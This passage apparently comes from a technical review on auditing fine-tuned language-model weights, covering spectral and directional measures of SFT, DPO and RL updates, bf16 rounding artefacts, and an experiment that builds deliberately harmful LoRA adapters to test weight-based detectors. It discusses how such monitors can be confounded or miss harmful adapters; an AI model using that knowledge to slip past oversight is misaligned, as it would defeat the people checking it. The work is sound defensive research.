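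### What the preference control rules out

The real and half-swapped DPO updates have the same size and nearly the same stable rank, 0.053 and 0.055. This difference is slightly larger than the 0.001 between the two real DPO runs, but tiny compared with the difference between either update and noise. At this strength of training, learning the preferences contributed almost nothing to the update's spectral shape.

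DPO updates differ in shape from the instruction update, which has a stable rank of 0.097. The DPO objective could explain the difference, but Altaf also ran DPO with a quarter of the learning rate, for one epoch instead of three, and from a different starting checkpoint, and his runs can't separate these causes. Stable rank might therefore still reflect something about how a model was trained, even though it didn't show whether the model had learned the preferences.

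There is only one swapped run, on one small model, and 65% is modest preference learning. Longer or stronger training might leave a shape that this experiment was too weak to produce. The comparison of instructions with other text is also flawed, because the instruction runs computed the loss only on the answers, while the other runs computed it on every token. Altaf also did not measure refusals. His results cover instruction-following and general preferences, and training aimed specifically at refusing harmful requests could behave differently.

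### Why the same updates can look almost full-rank

Altaf began with the opposite impression. He had counted the singular values above 1% of the largest, and the instruction update came out at 97% of full rank, against 99.6% for noise. By that measure fine-tuning looks almost random. The gap depends heavily on the measure:

| Measure | Instruction update | Noise | Update below noise by |
|---|---|---|---|
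| Threshold count (1%) | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% |
| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% |
| Directions needed for 90% of the energy | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | about 50% |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% |

The update has a few strong directions and a very long tail of weak ones. Stable rank mostly reflects the strong directions, whereas the threshold count includes nearly all of the tail. The count leaves out only directions whose singular values are below 1% of the largest. These have less than a ten-thousandth of the top direction's energy, and few directions in a real update are that weak. With a 10% cut-off, the instruction update's count is 18% below that of noise, compared with 2% below at the 1% cut-off.

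Several earlier studies described updates as high-rank based on counts of this kind. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on up to 20 billion tokens of code. Even at the first checkpoint, after 0.25 billion tokens, capturing 90% of an update's energy took 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA adapter has. In one 4096 by 4096 attention matrix, the fine-tuned weights needed about 2,000 directions, and the update's spectrum had a similar form. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives about 2,090 for pure noise, so this measure can barely distinguish such a matrix from noise. Biderman and colleagues compared the full matrix, not the update, with noise and found that adding weak Gaussian noise to the weights produced a similar spectrum to fine-tuning. They also warned that instruction tuning might give lower-rank updates than their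 code training did.

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, reported update matrices with ranks of 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum for four models trained with reinforcement learning or preference methods. The highest figure was for the DPO stage of Tulu 3 8B, which left 81% of the stored weights unchanged. They concluded that such training changes few weights, but that the changes span almost the whole space. This is possible because a sparse matrix can have full rank. A 4096 by 4096 identity matrix does, although only one entry in 4096 is nonzero. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) also reported full or nearly full rank in almost every update matrix of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B.

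These counts are compatible with Altaf's results, since an update can change nearly every direction and still put far more energy into a few of them than noise would. The counts do not show that the weak directions matter much. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* tests whether they do by keeping only the strongest direction of a reinforcement-learning update and scaling it up to the size of the whole update. According to *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), existing work found that a model with this kind of one-direction update reasons about as well as the fully trained one. The scaling is a large intervention, though, since a top direction with 4.2% of the energy, as in Altaf's instruction run, would have to become nearly five times as strong.

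Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, studied the strong and weak directions separately in LoRA adapters of rank 64. They found a sharp head of strong directions and a lasting tail of weak ones in all twelve of their settings, which covered DPO and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. In their main run, the gap between head and tail widened during training, yet the effective rank only fell from 43.6 to 42.0, another case of a measure that hardly reflects the strongest directions. Loading only the top 16 directions into the base model produced most of the change in behaviour, while loading only the tail changed it little. But training only the head did not reach the full result, so the tail seems to help during learning.

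They also corrupted the training data by attaching preference pairs to the wrong prompts, and accuracy fell sharply. They did not examine the spectra of those runs, so their results don't show whether the head can form without coherent preferences. Altaf's half-swapped control suggests it can, although he corrupted the data differently and did not use LoRA.

### Thirteen released pairs

Companies train their instruct models on much more data than Altaf could, so he also measured thirteen pairs of official checkpoints with up to eight billion parameters. All thirteen updates had a lower stable rank than noise, by factors of 1.6 to 27, but their threshold counts were 91 to 99% of full rank. The table shows nine of the pairs, and its last column gives the share of singular values too large to come from rounding alone.

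| Update | Size relative to the weights | Stable rank | Noise | Above rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 0.280 | 0.434 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 0.051 | 0.432 | 78% |
| SmolLM2-360M, base to instruct | 7.6% | 0.039 | 0.356 | 95% |
| Qwen3-8B, base to instruct | 8.4% | 0.082 | 0.373 | 97% |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.080 | 0.336 | – |
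| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 0.012 | 0.336 | 13% |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 0.013 | 0.336 | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-Coder | 89% | 0.194 | 0.434 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B to Qwen2.5-Math | 156% | 0.200 | 0.432 | 100% |

The official instruct version of Qwen2.5-0.5B has a stable rank of 0.280, almost three times that of Altaf's instruction run from the same base. So two instruction-tuned versions of the same model can differ more in shape than his instruction and code runs did.

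The specialist models for code and mathematics are at 0.19 to 0.20, while six of the seven base-to-instruct updates are at 0.124 or below. An auditor who set a threshold between the two groups would misclassify the seventh, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The difference between the groups could also come from the amount of training, since the specialists had far more of it and their updates are about as large as the original weights. Altaf's longer code runs also moved toward the specialists' values.

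### Rounding in stored checkpoints

Altaf draws no conclusion about preference training from the very low stable ranks of the OLMo 2 DPO and reinforcement-learning stages, although they look like the clearest signature in the table. Both updates are under half a percent of the size of the weights, and the bf16 format can't represent such small changes reliably.

In bf16, the gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the number. Gao and Gao (2026) explain in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* that rounding removes any change to a weight w smaller than about |w|/256. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00006. One optimizer step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, so at 0.000003, a typical rate for reinforcement learning, the stored value changes only after about 20 steps in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Understanding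 and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that about 99% of bf16 weights stay the same from one step to the next, even though about 99% of the gradients are nonzero.

Small steps can add up if the trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, but rounding erases them if the only copy is in bf16. Altaf made this mistake in his first round of experiments. Between 77 and 98% of the weights never changed, and the "update" he measured was an artefact of rounding. He repeated all the experiments with 32-bit weights.

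For released models, he estimated a rounding floor by simulating the rounding errors of both checkpoints, subtracting one set from the other, and taking the largest singular value of the result. By Weyl's inequality, rounding errors of that size can't by themselves produce a singular value above this floor. Only 13% of the singular values in the OLMo DPO update and 3% in the reinforcement-learning update exceed it. The simulation probably overstates the noise, because two nearly identical weights round to the same value and their difference is exactly zero. But such zeros are also an effect of rounding, and 39% of the entries in the DPO update and 52% in the reinforcement-learning update are zero. Much of the two updates' threshold count, which is above 90% of full rank, may therefore come from rounding errors.

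This also affects the claim that reinforcement learning changes few weights. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two bf16 values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Below about 0.002, neighbouring bf16 values are closer together than that, so the test can count a changed weight as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance proportional to each weight and still found 36 to 92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, against 0.6 to 19% after SFT. But most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Many unchanged weights are therefore evidence of small steps, which are common in reinforcement learning and DPO, but an auditor can't tell from them what the model learned.

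### A plausible update from unrelated models

Measuring an update from the wrong parent model can produce an even more misleading spectrum. For example, the weights of the released SFT version of OLMo 2 1B are unrelated to those of the main revision of its supposed base. Altaf found that the difference between the two has a stable rank of 0.077, 4.4 times lower than noise. The real SFT update, measured from the correct parent, has a stable rank of 0.080, so stable rank alone would not reveal the mistake.

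Reading the documentation would not have revealed the mismatch. The model card for the SFT version, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B SFT* (2025), lists the base model's repository as its parent, and the base model's card, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B*, describes that repository's main revision as the final checkpoint. Altaf has not confirmed with the developers how the mismatch arose.

The size of the difference between two models' weights can suggest whether the models are related. Two unrelated weight matrices of equal norm differ by about 141% of that norm, whereas the real SFT update is 9.8% of the size of the weights. But Qwen2.5-Math differs from its true base by 156%, so a test based on size alone would wrongly mark the two as unrelated. The cosine between the weights is a better check, and it was at least 0.99 for the base-to-instruct pairs and between 0.20 and 0.60 for the specialists.

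### Signed comparisons between updates

The shape of the updates did not distinguish training on real preferences from training on swapped ones, so Altaf compared the updates' directions, but subspace overlap didn't distinguish them either. The overlap was 0.28 between the two real DPO runs and 0.27 between the first real run and the swapped control, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance. Overlap ignores sign, and swapping a pair reverses the preference being trained, so the measure could easily miss the difference.

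The signed cosine did find one:

| Pair of updates | Cosine | Training pairs in common |
|---|---|---|
| First and second DPO runs | 0.084 | 16% |
| First DPO run and swapped control | 0.040 | 100% |
| Second DPO run and swapped control | 0.001 | 16% |

Two random updates to an 896 by 896 matrix would typically have a cosine of only about ±0.001. By that standard, the updates from the two real runs are clearly similar, and the second run's update has no measurable similarity to the control's.

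Altaf's other runs show why the sign matters. On Qwen, updates from instructions, Wikipedia and code had subspace overlaps of 0.20 to 0.22 with one another, about five times chance, but the cosines between them were only 0.003 to 0.006. Fine-tuning evidently favours certain directions whatever the data, and the data influences which way the weights move along them. Zhu and colleagues found a related pattern in individual weights, where five reinforcement-learning runs from the same parent model tended to change the same weights despite using different data. In one layer's query matrix, the average overlap between two runs was 0.58, against 0.43 by chance. When they rotated a layer's weights before training, the overlap in that layer fell to the chance level, so which weights changed depended on the parent model.

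Altaf cautions that the DPO cosines may reflect shared training data as well as learned preferences. The two real runs share 16% of their training pairs, with the same labels, which could make them agree even if they had learned nothing general. The second run shares as many pairs with the control, but about half of those have reversed labels, so the effects of the shared pairs would tend to cancel out. Runs can also agree with little shared data. Two Wikipedia runs with 1% of their text in common reached a cosine of 0.080. Still, with only one swapped run, Altaf can't tell how much of the 0.084 came from preferences and how much from shared data.

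An auditor would also need something to compare an upload with, namely an update from the same parent whose effect is already known.

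## The directions in which alignment changes the weights

An auditor who has no such reference update can still compare an upload's direction with directions in the model itself. *The Geometry of Learning* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) measured how much of an alignment update falls in each of two sets of directions that can be found in any transformer. One set dominates the vectors entering a layer, and the other has the most influence on the model's predictions.

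### Matrices that read and matrices that write

A transformer keeps a vector of d numbers for each token (d is 4096 in Llama 3 8B). Each layer takes these vectors as input and adds its output to them, and the running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns each vector into scores for the possible next tokens.

The query and key matrices, which determine how much each token attends to the others, read from the residual stream. The attention-output matrix and the last feed-forward matrix write to it. The value matrix and the first feed-forward matrices also read from the stream, but their results return to it through one of the output matrices, so Ruscio and Thompson treat them as a separate group.

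For the matrices that read, the natural comparison is with the inputs. Ruscio and Thompson ran each base model on Wikipedia text, collected the vectors entering each layer, and kept the 50 directions with the most variance, which span the principal input subspace. For the matrices that write, they used the prediction subspace, which is spanned by the 50 directions that the unembedding amplifies most.

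Their measure is the relative subspace fraction (RSF). If P is the projection onto a k-dimensional subspace of the residual stream, then

RSF = (‖ΔW P‖² / ‖ΔW‖²) / (k/d) for a matrix that reads

RSF = (‖P ΔW‖² / ‖ΔW‖²) / (k/d) for a matrix that writes

where the norms are Frobenius norms. The first bracket is the share of the update's energy that lies in the subspace. A randomly oriented update spreads its energy evenly over all d dimensions, so on average its share is k/d and its RSF is 1. With k = 50 and d = 4096, the random share is 1.2%, and an RSF of 2 means 2.4%. Even an update with a high RSF can therefore have nearly all its energy elsewhere.

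The highest possible RSF is d/k, which is 82 for a model of this width but only about 20 for a model with d = 1024. Values from models of different widths are therefore hard to compare.

### Fourteen base-to-aligned comparisons

Ruscio and Thompson compared seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with published versions trained by SFT, DPO or ORPO (a method that combines the two in one stage). This gave 14 updates, with the following average RSFs:

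| Matrices | Principal input subspace | Prediction subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Value and first feed-forward | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Attention-output and last feed-forward | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| Random update | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The query and key updates favoured the input subspace over the prediction subspace in all 14 comparisons, although their RSF varied from 1.22 to 3.14. The output matrices changed in directions that were close to random relative to the prediction subspace, with values between 1.03 and 1.21.

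The 14 updates are not independent, because a DPO checkpoint usually contains an earlier SFT update. For OLMo 2 7B, the query and key RSF was 1.71 from base to SFT and 1.70 from base to DPO, but 2.67 for the DPO stage alone. In Tulu 3, the value for the DPO stage alone was slightly lower than for SFT (2.08 versus 2.17), so DPO does not consistently produce a higher value than SFT.

### Why the updates follow the inputs

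The asymmetry between reading and writing has a simple explanation in how gradients work. A matrix W turns an input a into an output y = Wa. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to y. The weight in row i and column j affects the loss only by multiplying aⱼ and adding the result to yᵢ, so its derivative is δᵢaⱼ. Over a whole batch of tokens, the gradient is therefore a sum of outer products:

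∇W = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + δ₃a₃ᵀ + …

Every row of this gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors, so if the inputs are concentrated in a few directions, the gradient tends to be too. In OLMo 2 1B, the top 50 of 2048 directions hold 30 to 42% of the inputs' energy. The loss affects only the δ's, while the inputs (the a's) depend on the model and the text, so different losses applied to the same text start with the same inputs.

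For an output matrix, the residual stream is on the other side of the product, where the δ's are. The δ's depend on the loss and on how far training has progressed.

Ruscio and Thompson tested the explanation by shuffling the tokens, so that each δ multiplied the input of the wrong token. With training on ordinary text, this lowered the RSF of the query and key gradients only from 10.0 to 9.8. Adam, a standard optimizer that rescales the step for each weight separately, had a much larger effect, reducing the RSF from 10.0 to 5.9 for ordinary text and from 7.6 to 3.1 for SFT and DPO. An upload's RSF therefore partly reflects the optimizer used to train it.

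### The same pattern without alignment

If this explanation is right, ordinary pretraining should leave the same pattern. Ruscio and Thompson checked this with Pythia-410M, a small model (d = 1024) with public checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They took the pretraining update from step 128,000 to the final step, 143,000. The changes to the query and key matrices had an RSF of 3.30 in the input subspace, and the RSF was above 1 in all 24 layers.

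They then compared objectives directly. After a short SFT warm-up, they copied the final Pythia checkpoint and trained each copy for 128 steps with the same optimizer and batch size. The table shows averages over three seeds.

| Training | Query and key updates, input subspace | Output updates, prediction subspace |
|---|---|---|
| More Wikipedia text | 6.91 | 1.42 |
| SFT | 3.52 | 1.42 |
| DPO | 3.74 | 1.42 |

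The Wikipedia run, which had no alignment content, had the highest RSF, and the RSF of the output matrices was the same under all three objectives. An auditor who took a high RSF as evidence of alignment would misjudge both this run and late pretraining.

The gap between 6.91 and the other two values may come from the choice of text, since Ruscio and Thompson used the same Wikipedia dataset to train this copy and to estimate the input subspace. For the released SFT models, estimating the subspace from conversations instead of Wikipedia also raised the RSF, from 3.36 to 4.21 for Llama 3 8B, from 2.22 to 3.26 for Mistral 7B and from 1.82 to 2.12 for Qwen2.5 7B. The measure may therefore contain some information about the training text, but testing this would require the same comparison for weight updates from training on ordinary text.

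The DPO result is weaker evidence than it looks because the model hardly learned the preferences. Its margin in favour of the better answer improved on only 46 to 55% of held-out pairs. Stronger preference training might produce a different pattern.

Ruscio and Thompson conclude that RSF indicates the stage of training rather than the objective. In Pythia, the output weights themselves had an RSF of 1.00 in the prediction subspace at step 16, rose to 2.52 by step 1,000, and declined to 1.30 by the end of pretraining. The gradients also pointed into that subspace most strongly at step 1,000, long before alignment training begins.

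E5-Mistral-7B, a model trained to produce embeddings, is the one exception. Its output updates have an RSF of 1.71 in the prediction subspace, well above the highest alignment value of 1.21. A late training objective can evidently produce a signature in the output matrices, although the alignment methods in this study didn't.

An uploader can also easily change the pattern, even unintentionally. LoRA adapters on only the output matrices achieved 98% of the improvement in SFT loss that adapters on all the matrices did, and they leave no query or key update to measure.

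### Six losses on the same data

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, found large differences between objectives in the direction of the weight updates. They trained LoRA adapters on the attention matrices of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with six losses, using the same set of solutions to mathematics problems and the same random seed for each. They compared the full updates by signed cosine.

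| Loss | How it uses the solutions | Cosine with the SFT update |
|---|---|---|
| RFT | Trains only on correct solutions | 0.98 |
| RIFT | Weights solutions by their correctness | 0.97 |
| Offline GRPO | Weights each solution by how it compares with others for the same problem | about 0.74 |
| DFT | Weights each token by the probability the model already gives it | 0.57 |
| DPO | Contrasts better and worse solutions | about 0.06 |

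These results are compatible with the Pythia experiment because RSF measures the share of an update's energy in a 50-dimensional subspace on one side of the matrix, while the cosine compares every entry, including its sign. For example, if v lies in the input subspace and u₁ is perpendicular to u₂, the updates u₁vᵀ and u₂vᵀ both have the maximum RSF, but their cosine is 0. If u₂ is instead −u₁, the cosine is −1 and the RSF is unchanged. The sign also mattered in Altaf's DPO runs, where cosines separated real from half-swapped preferences and subspace overlap did not.

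It isn't clear how much of DPO's separation comes from its loss. Nikolich and colleagues trained DPO on about 1,800 pairs, compared with 75,000 examples for the other losses. They also used a learning rate ten times smaller for DPO, because training diverged at higher rates. In a separate test, a tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the cosine between two updates to about 0.55.

The source of the solutions may matter as much as the loss. Nikolich and colleagues also ran an online version of GRPO, in which the model learns from solutions it generates during training. Its cosine with SFT was 0.025, compared with about 0.74 for the offline version, though the online run was shorter and used a lower learning rate.

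Differences in random seed are a bigger problem for an auditor. Two runs with the same loss but different seeds had a cosine similarity of only 0.07 at the lowest learning rate and 0.36 at the highest, so two SFT adapters from different uploaders could look as unrelated as the SFT and DPO adapters in the table.

Across seeds, the strongest output directions had a similarity of 0.99, but the strongest input directions had a similarity of only 0.07. LoRA itself causes the input directions to vary. It writes the weight update as a product BA, where B starts at zero and A starts with random numbers. All the update's input directions are combinations of A's rows, so if A hardly moves during training, they stay close to the space spanned by its random initial rows, which differ from seed to seed.

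SFT and DPO updates agreed much better on their strongest input direction (0.66 to 0.70) than on their strongest output direction (0.11). Ruscio and Thompson's explanation would predict this, but starting from the same random seed could also produce it. For LoRA adapters, the output directions therefore look more useful to an auditor, since they stayed similar when the seed changed but differed between SFT and DPO. This evidence comes from mathematics training with unequal learning rates, and the experiment did not measure refusals.

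### Directions from the weights alone

Computing RSF in the input subspace requires running a model to collect the inputs, so it isn't strictly a weights-only measure. But a hub would only need to run each popular parent model once on ordinary text, and could reuse the result for every upload derived from it. Estimating the subspace from the aligned model instead of the base model changed the RSF by less than 0.07 in the two models Ruscio and Thompson checked.

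Another option is to compare an update with the leading singular vectors of the parent's weights, which requires no activations. Zhu and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning rotates these vectors. Reinforcement learning rotated them little and SFT much more, including in two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematical ability. But larger updates tend to cause larger rotations, and models with similar ability can have updates of different sizes, so update size may explain some of the contrast. In the early draft by Jin and colleagues, the SFT and reinforcement-learning curves coincided, which suggests that the contrast isn't universal.

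*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the dominant directions of alignment, helpful and harmful updates and found no separate subspace for safety. The helpful and harmful updates overlapped strongly, and the helpful update was closer to the alignment update than the harmful one was. However, overlap ignores sign, so a signed comparison with an update from known harmful training could still be informative.

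### Signatures that require a running model

Other proposals look for alignment in what a model computes. In *SPINAL*, Das, Saha and colleagues (2026) give a model 512 prompts and examine its last ten layers. They fit a power law to the singular values of the activations and measure how much the predicted next token changes from one layer to the next. Their score combines these measurements with the share of DPO gradients in those layers, which comes from training logs that an auditor is unlikely to have.

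Five aligned models scored 0.67 to 0.78, compared with 0.40 to 0.46 for their base versions, and the aligned models with higher scores tended to comply less with harmful requests. The calculation is hard to reproduce. Das and colleagues report a score of 0.779 for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, but the components they list for it add up to only about 0.44 when weighted as published. They also define the power-law exponent in two ways that are inverses of each other, so it is unclear whether a higher exponent means a steeper or flatter spectrum.

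In *Spectral Archaeology*, Noël (2026) treats each layer's attention pattern as a network of tokens and measures how well connected it is. Average connectivity was 0.472 for six base models and 0.383 for eight instruction-tuned or aligned ones, and the 95% interval for the difference was 0.003 to 0.177. Noël calls this an association because the checkpoints also differ in other ways. His classifier uses another measure and identifies model families rather than alignment. It was right on all nine models in its main test. Attention patterns exist only while a model is processing text, although Noël describes the method as weight-only.

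Activation measurements also vary between training runs. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) mapped which features of Qwen3-1.7B were active together before and after short LoRA runs. On a scale from 0 (identical maps) to 1 (no shared links), SFT moved the map 0.057 to 0.062 from the base model, while SFT runs with different seeds were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. After the same number of steps, DPO moved the map only 0.032 to 0.036, barely more than the 0.030 to 0.033 between DPO runs. They also found that the base model already had a strong concentration of links on a few features, which could be mistaken for a signature of reinforcement learning.

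## Telling harmful adapters from harmless ones: a 38-adapter experiment

Few of the experiments so far measured whether training had made a model more harmful. Paul (2026) did so in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul built 38 LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small aligned model from Meta, and made some of them harmful on purpose to test whether a classifier could identify those from the weights alone. Paul pre-registered the experiment, fixing the hypotheses and pass marks before seeing the results.

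### Four kinds of adapter

- Healthy adapters came from ordinary SFT and served as the baseline.
- Inverted-harmlessness adapters came from DPO on preference pairs with the labels reversed, so that training favoured the more harmful answer.
- Inverted-helpfulness adapters came from DPO on pairs that favoured the less helpful answer.
- Steering-derived adapters involved no gradient training. Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, and Paul converted such vectors into LoRA adapters algebraically.

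Paul calls the last three kinds "drifted". The DPO adapters were trained for different lengths of time, up to 2,000 steps, so Paul could also test whether longer training left a stronger trace. The adapters had a LoRA rank of 8 and changed only the query and value matrices.

### Magnitude, shape and direction

For each layer, Paul computed three kinds of features from the update. The magnitude features are the Frobenius norm and the largest singular value. The shape features are the stable rank, the effective rank and the entropy of the singular values, all of which can reflect at most eight directions in a rank-8 adapter. The direction features are the cosine similarities between each adapter's singular vectors and a "healthy centroid", the average of the healthy adapters.

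The direction features use the left singular vectors (the output directions), which is a sensible choice for LoRA. Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues (2024), in *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model, on several tasks and with several random seeds. For the same task, the matrix B, which determines the output directions, came out similar across seeds. The matrix A mostly kept its random starting values, whatever the task. Nikolich and colleagues found the same asymmetry in Qwen3 adapters.

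A logistic regression then combined all the features into a drift score. It multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the adapter has drifted.

### Results

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Healthy against DPO-drifted adapters | 1.00 |
| All six pairwise comparisons of the four kinds | 1.00 |
| Identifying the objective, value matrices only | 0.83 |
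| Identifying the objective, query matrices only | 0.50 |
| Classifier trained on DPO adapters, tested on steering-derived ones | 0.00 |

Direction features had coefficients about 10 times larger on average than shape features and 30 times larger than magnitude features. This fits the evidence from Altaf and from Nikolich and colleagues that direction carries more information about the training data and the loss than shape does. But coefficients are only a rough guide to importance, because they depend on how the features are scaled and can be split arbitrarily among correlated features. Refitting the classifier without the direction features would be a more direct test.

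Paul also found that the query matrices were enough to detect drift, but that identifying the objective required the value matrices. The evidence for this difference is weak. The value matrices scored 0.83 at identifying the objective, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 1.00, which includes the query matrices' score of 0.50. In an early test, the value matrices did no better than chance even at telling healthy adapters from drifted ones, yet they separated the two perfectly in the main experiment.

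A second analysis used no hand-picked features. Paul wrote each adapter's update as one long vector and ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component accounted for 20.6% of the variance and separated the training objectives perfectly. It was unrelated to the length of training (correlation −0.056), which showed up on the second component. Paul had expected the length of training to come first and had registered the opposite hypothesis as uncertain and more likely to fail.

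### What the pilot missed with summary statistics

Before the main experiment, Paul ran a pilot with seven adapters: three healthy and four trained with DPO on inverted harmlessness preferences for 50, 150, 300 and 600 steps. The 600-step adapter's Frobenius norm, stable rank and effective rank were all within 4% of the healthy average, although Paul reports that its behaviour had diverged the most.

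The norm grew steadily with the number of DPO steps, so it was below the healthy average in the short runs and close to it in the 600-step run. An auditor who checked only for unusual total norms would have caught the mildest harmful adapters but missed the worst one. A classifier that used each layer's features separately still got all seven right when Paul held out one adapter at a time.

The pilot's behavioural evidence is weak. Its test suite of 15 scenarios about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had an AUROC of 0.083, which means it correctly ranked only one of the 12 possible pairings of the three healthy adapters with the four drifted ones. The main experiment supports the claim better, because harmful compliance rose with the number of DPO steps.

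### SFT against DPO

All the healthy adapters were trained with SFT, and all the drifted adapters in the headline test were trained with DPO. A classifier could therefore score 1.00 by separating DPO from SFT, without detecting anything harmful.

Altaf's experiments suggest that this would be easy. His DPO updates had about half the stable rank of his SFT update, and randomly swapping half of the preference labels hardly changed that. The DPO updates were also much smaller, with a Frobenius norm of 1.37 compared with 10.4 for SFT, after fewer steps at a lower learning rate. Neither kind of training was meant to be harmful, but a classifier could separate the two by size alone. Paul's norms evidently overlapped more, at least at 600 steps in the pilot, so size can't be the whole explanation there.

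This problem especially affects the direction features because the healthy centroid is an average of SFT updates. Nikolich and colleagues found a cosine of only about 0.06 between SFT and DPO updates, even though both came from training on solutions to the same mathematics problems. A DPO adapter trained on good preferences might therefore be as far from Paul's centroid as one trained on inverted preferences. On a public hub, the direction features would then raise false alarms for harmless DPO adapters. They could also miss an adapter trained by SFT on harmful answers, because it would share its training method with the healthy group.

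The pairwise comparisons have the same weakness. Four kinds of adapter make six pairs, and in five of those pairs the two kinds come from different methods.

The experiment lacks a control trained with DPO on the same harmlessness pairs with the correct labels. This control would be a hard test for a detector. At the first step of DPO, the model is identical to its frozen reference copy, so reversing every pair exactly reverses the gradient. The first update therefore has the opposite sign but the same singular values and left singular vectors, apart from vector signs that the decomposition leaves arbitrary. Later steps break this symmetry, but a detector built on these features could still have difficulty distinguishing good preferences from inverted ones. The principal component analysis keeps the sign of the update and might distinguish them better.

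Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a control of this kind for SFT in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*. They used pairs of adapters that differed only in whether the training answers complied with harmful requests or refused them.

### Shared seeds and small test sets

Within each DPO group, the adapters shared a random seed and the same slice of training data. They differed mainly in the number of steps, so they resemble successive snapshots of one training run. A classifier trained on the 300-step and 1,000-step adapters may only need to recognise the run to classify the 600-step adapter, which has the same starting matrices and was trained on much of the same data.

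The principal component analysis doesn't avoid this problem. Nikolich and colleagues showed that two runs with the same loss and data can have a low cosine similarity if their seeds differ. Clusters of snapshots from any two runs might therefore fall on opposite sides of the first component, even if both runs had the same objective. To rule this out, Paul would need to train with several seeds for each objective and keep all the adapters from a given seed on the same side of the train-test split.

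The test sets were also tiny, with two to five adapters per class. With two in each class, a score unrelated to drift would separate them perfectly one time in six. With two adapters in one class and three in the other, ranking five of the six cross-class pairs correctly would give an AUROC of 0.83.

Paul reports a bootstrap interval of 1.00 to 1.00 for the main result. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test data, but every resample of a perfectly separated set is also perfectly separated, so the interval has no width however few adapters there are. Paul acknowledges this and suggests that the tasks may have been too easy.

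Larger experiments of this kind are feasible. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) built 500 LoRA adapters per base model to fit a classifier that detects hidden backdoors, and another 100, with different seeds, to test it.

No one has fully tested Paul's features on a larger set. Bao and colleagues included a spectral baseline that they credit to Paul, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.68. But it used only the backdoor detector's five statistics, taken from a single layer, and none of the direction features.

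### Inverted harmlessness against inverted helpfulness

The cleanest comparison in the experiment is between the two DPO groups, which the classifier separated perfectly. Both groups had the same optimizer, learning rate and LoRA settings, and Paul reversed the preferences in both. The difference between SFT and DPO therefore can't explain the separation.

Altaf's subspace overlaps, which compare the output directions of different runs, provide independent evidence that such a difference could show up in those directions. On SmolLM2-360M, two runs on the same kind of text overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51, even with different seeds and data samples, compared with 0.12 to 0.13 for runs on different kinds of text. The gap was smaller on Qwen2.5-0.5B.

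But this also suggests that Paul's classifier could be detecting the topic of the training data. Harmlessness data consists largely of risky requests and helpfulness data of ordinary ones, so the two groups probably differ in subject matter as well as in the preference that DPO reversed. The shared seeds and small test sets also affect this comparison.

Paul also trained linear probes on the models' activations, and these identified the objective perfectly at every layer. The probe directions were nearly orthogonal to the singular vectors of the updates (the highest cosine was about 0.098). Paul argues that monitors based on weights and on activations are therefore unlikely to share blind spots. This experiment can't show that, because neither method made any mistakes to compare.

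### Harmful compliance

Paul tested the adapted models' behaviour with harmful requests from the HEx-PHI benchmark. Paul used Llama Guard, a small safety classifier from Meta, to judge the answers, and GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, to check those judgements.

| Adapters | Attack success rate | Rank correlation with training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.112 | – |
| Inverted harmlessness | 0.266 | 0.986 |
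| Inverted helpfulness | 0.153 | 0.37 |

The increase of 0.154 for inverted harmlessness exceeded the pre-registered pass mark of 0.10, and GPT-4o's judgements gave a similar increase of 0.113. Across the six training lengths, a steady rise with one tie would produce a correlation of 0.986. This matches the plateau Paul describes between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

Inverted helpfulness raised harmful compliance by only 0.028, as judged by GPT-4o, yet the classifier gave both groups drift scores near 0.999. Paul points out that HEx-PHI doesn't measure loss of helpfulness, so these adapters may well have changed in ways the benchmark can't detect. For a hub that wants to know whether safety training survived, they would still be mostly false alarms.

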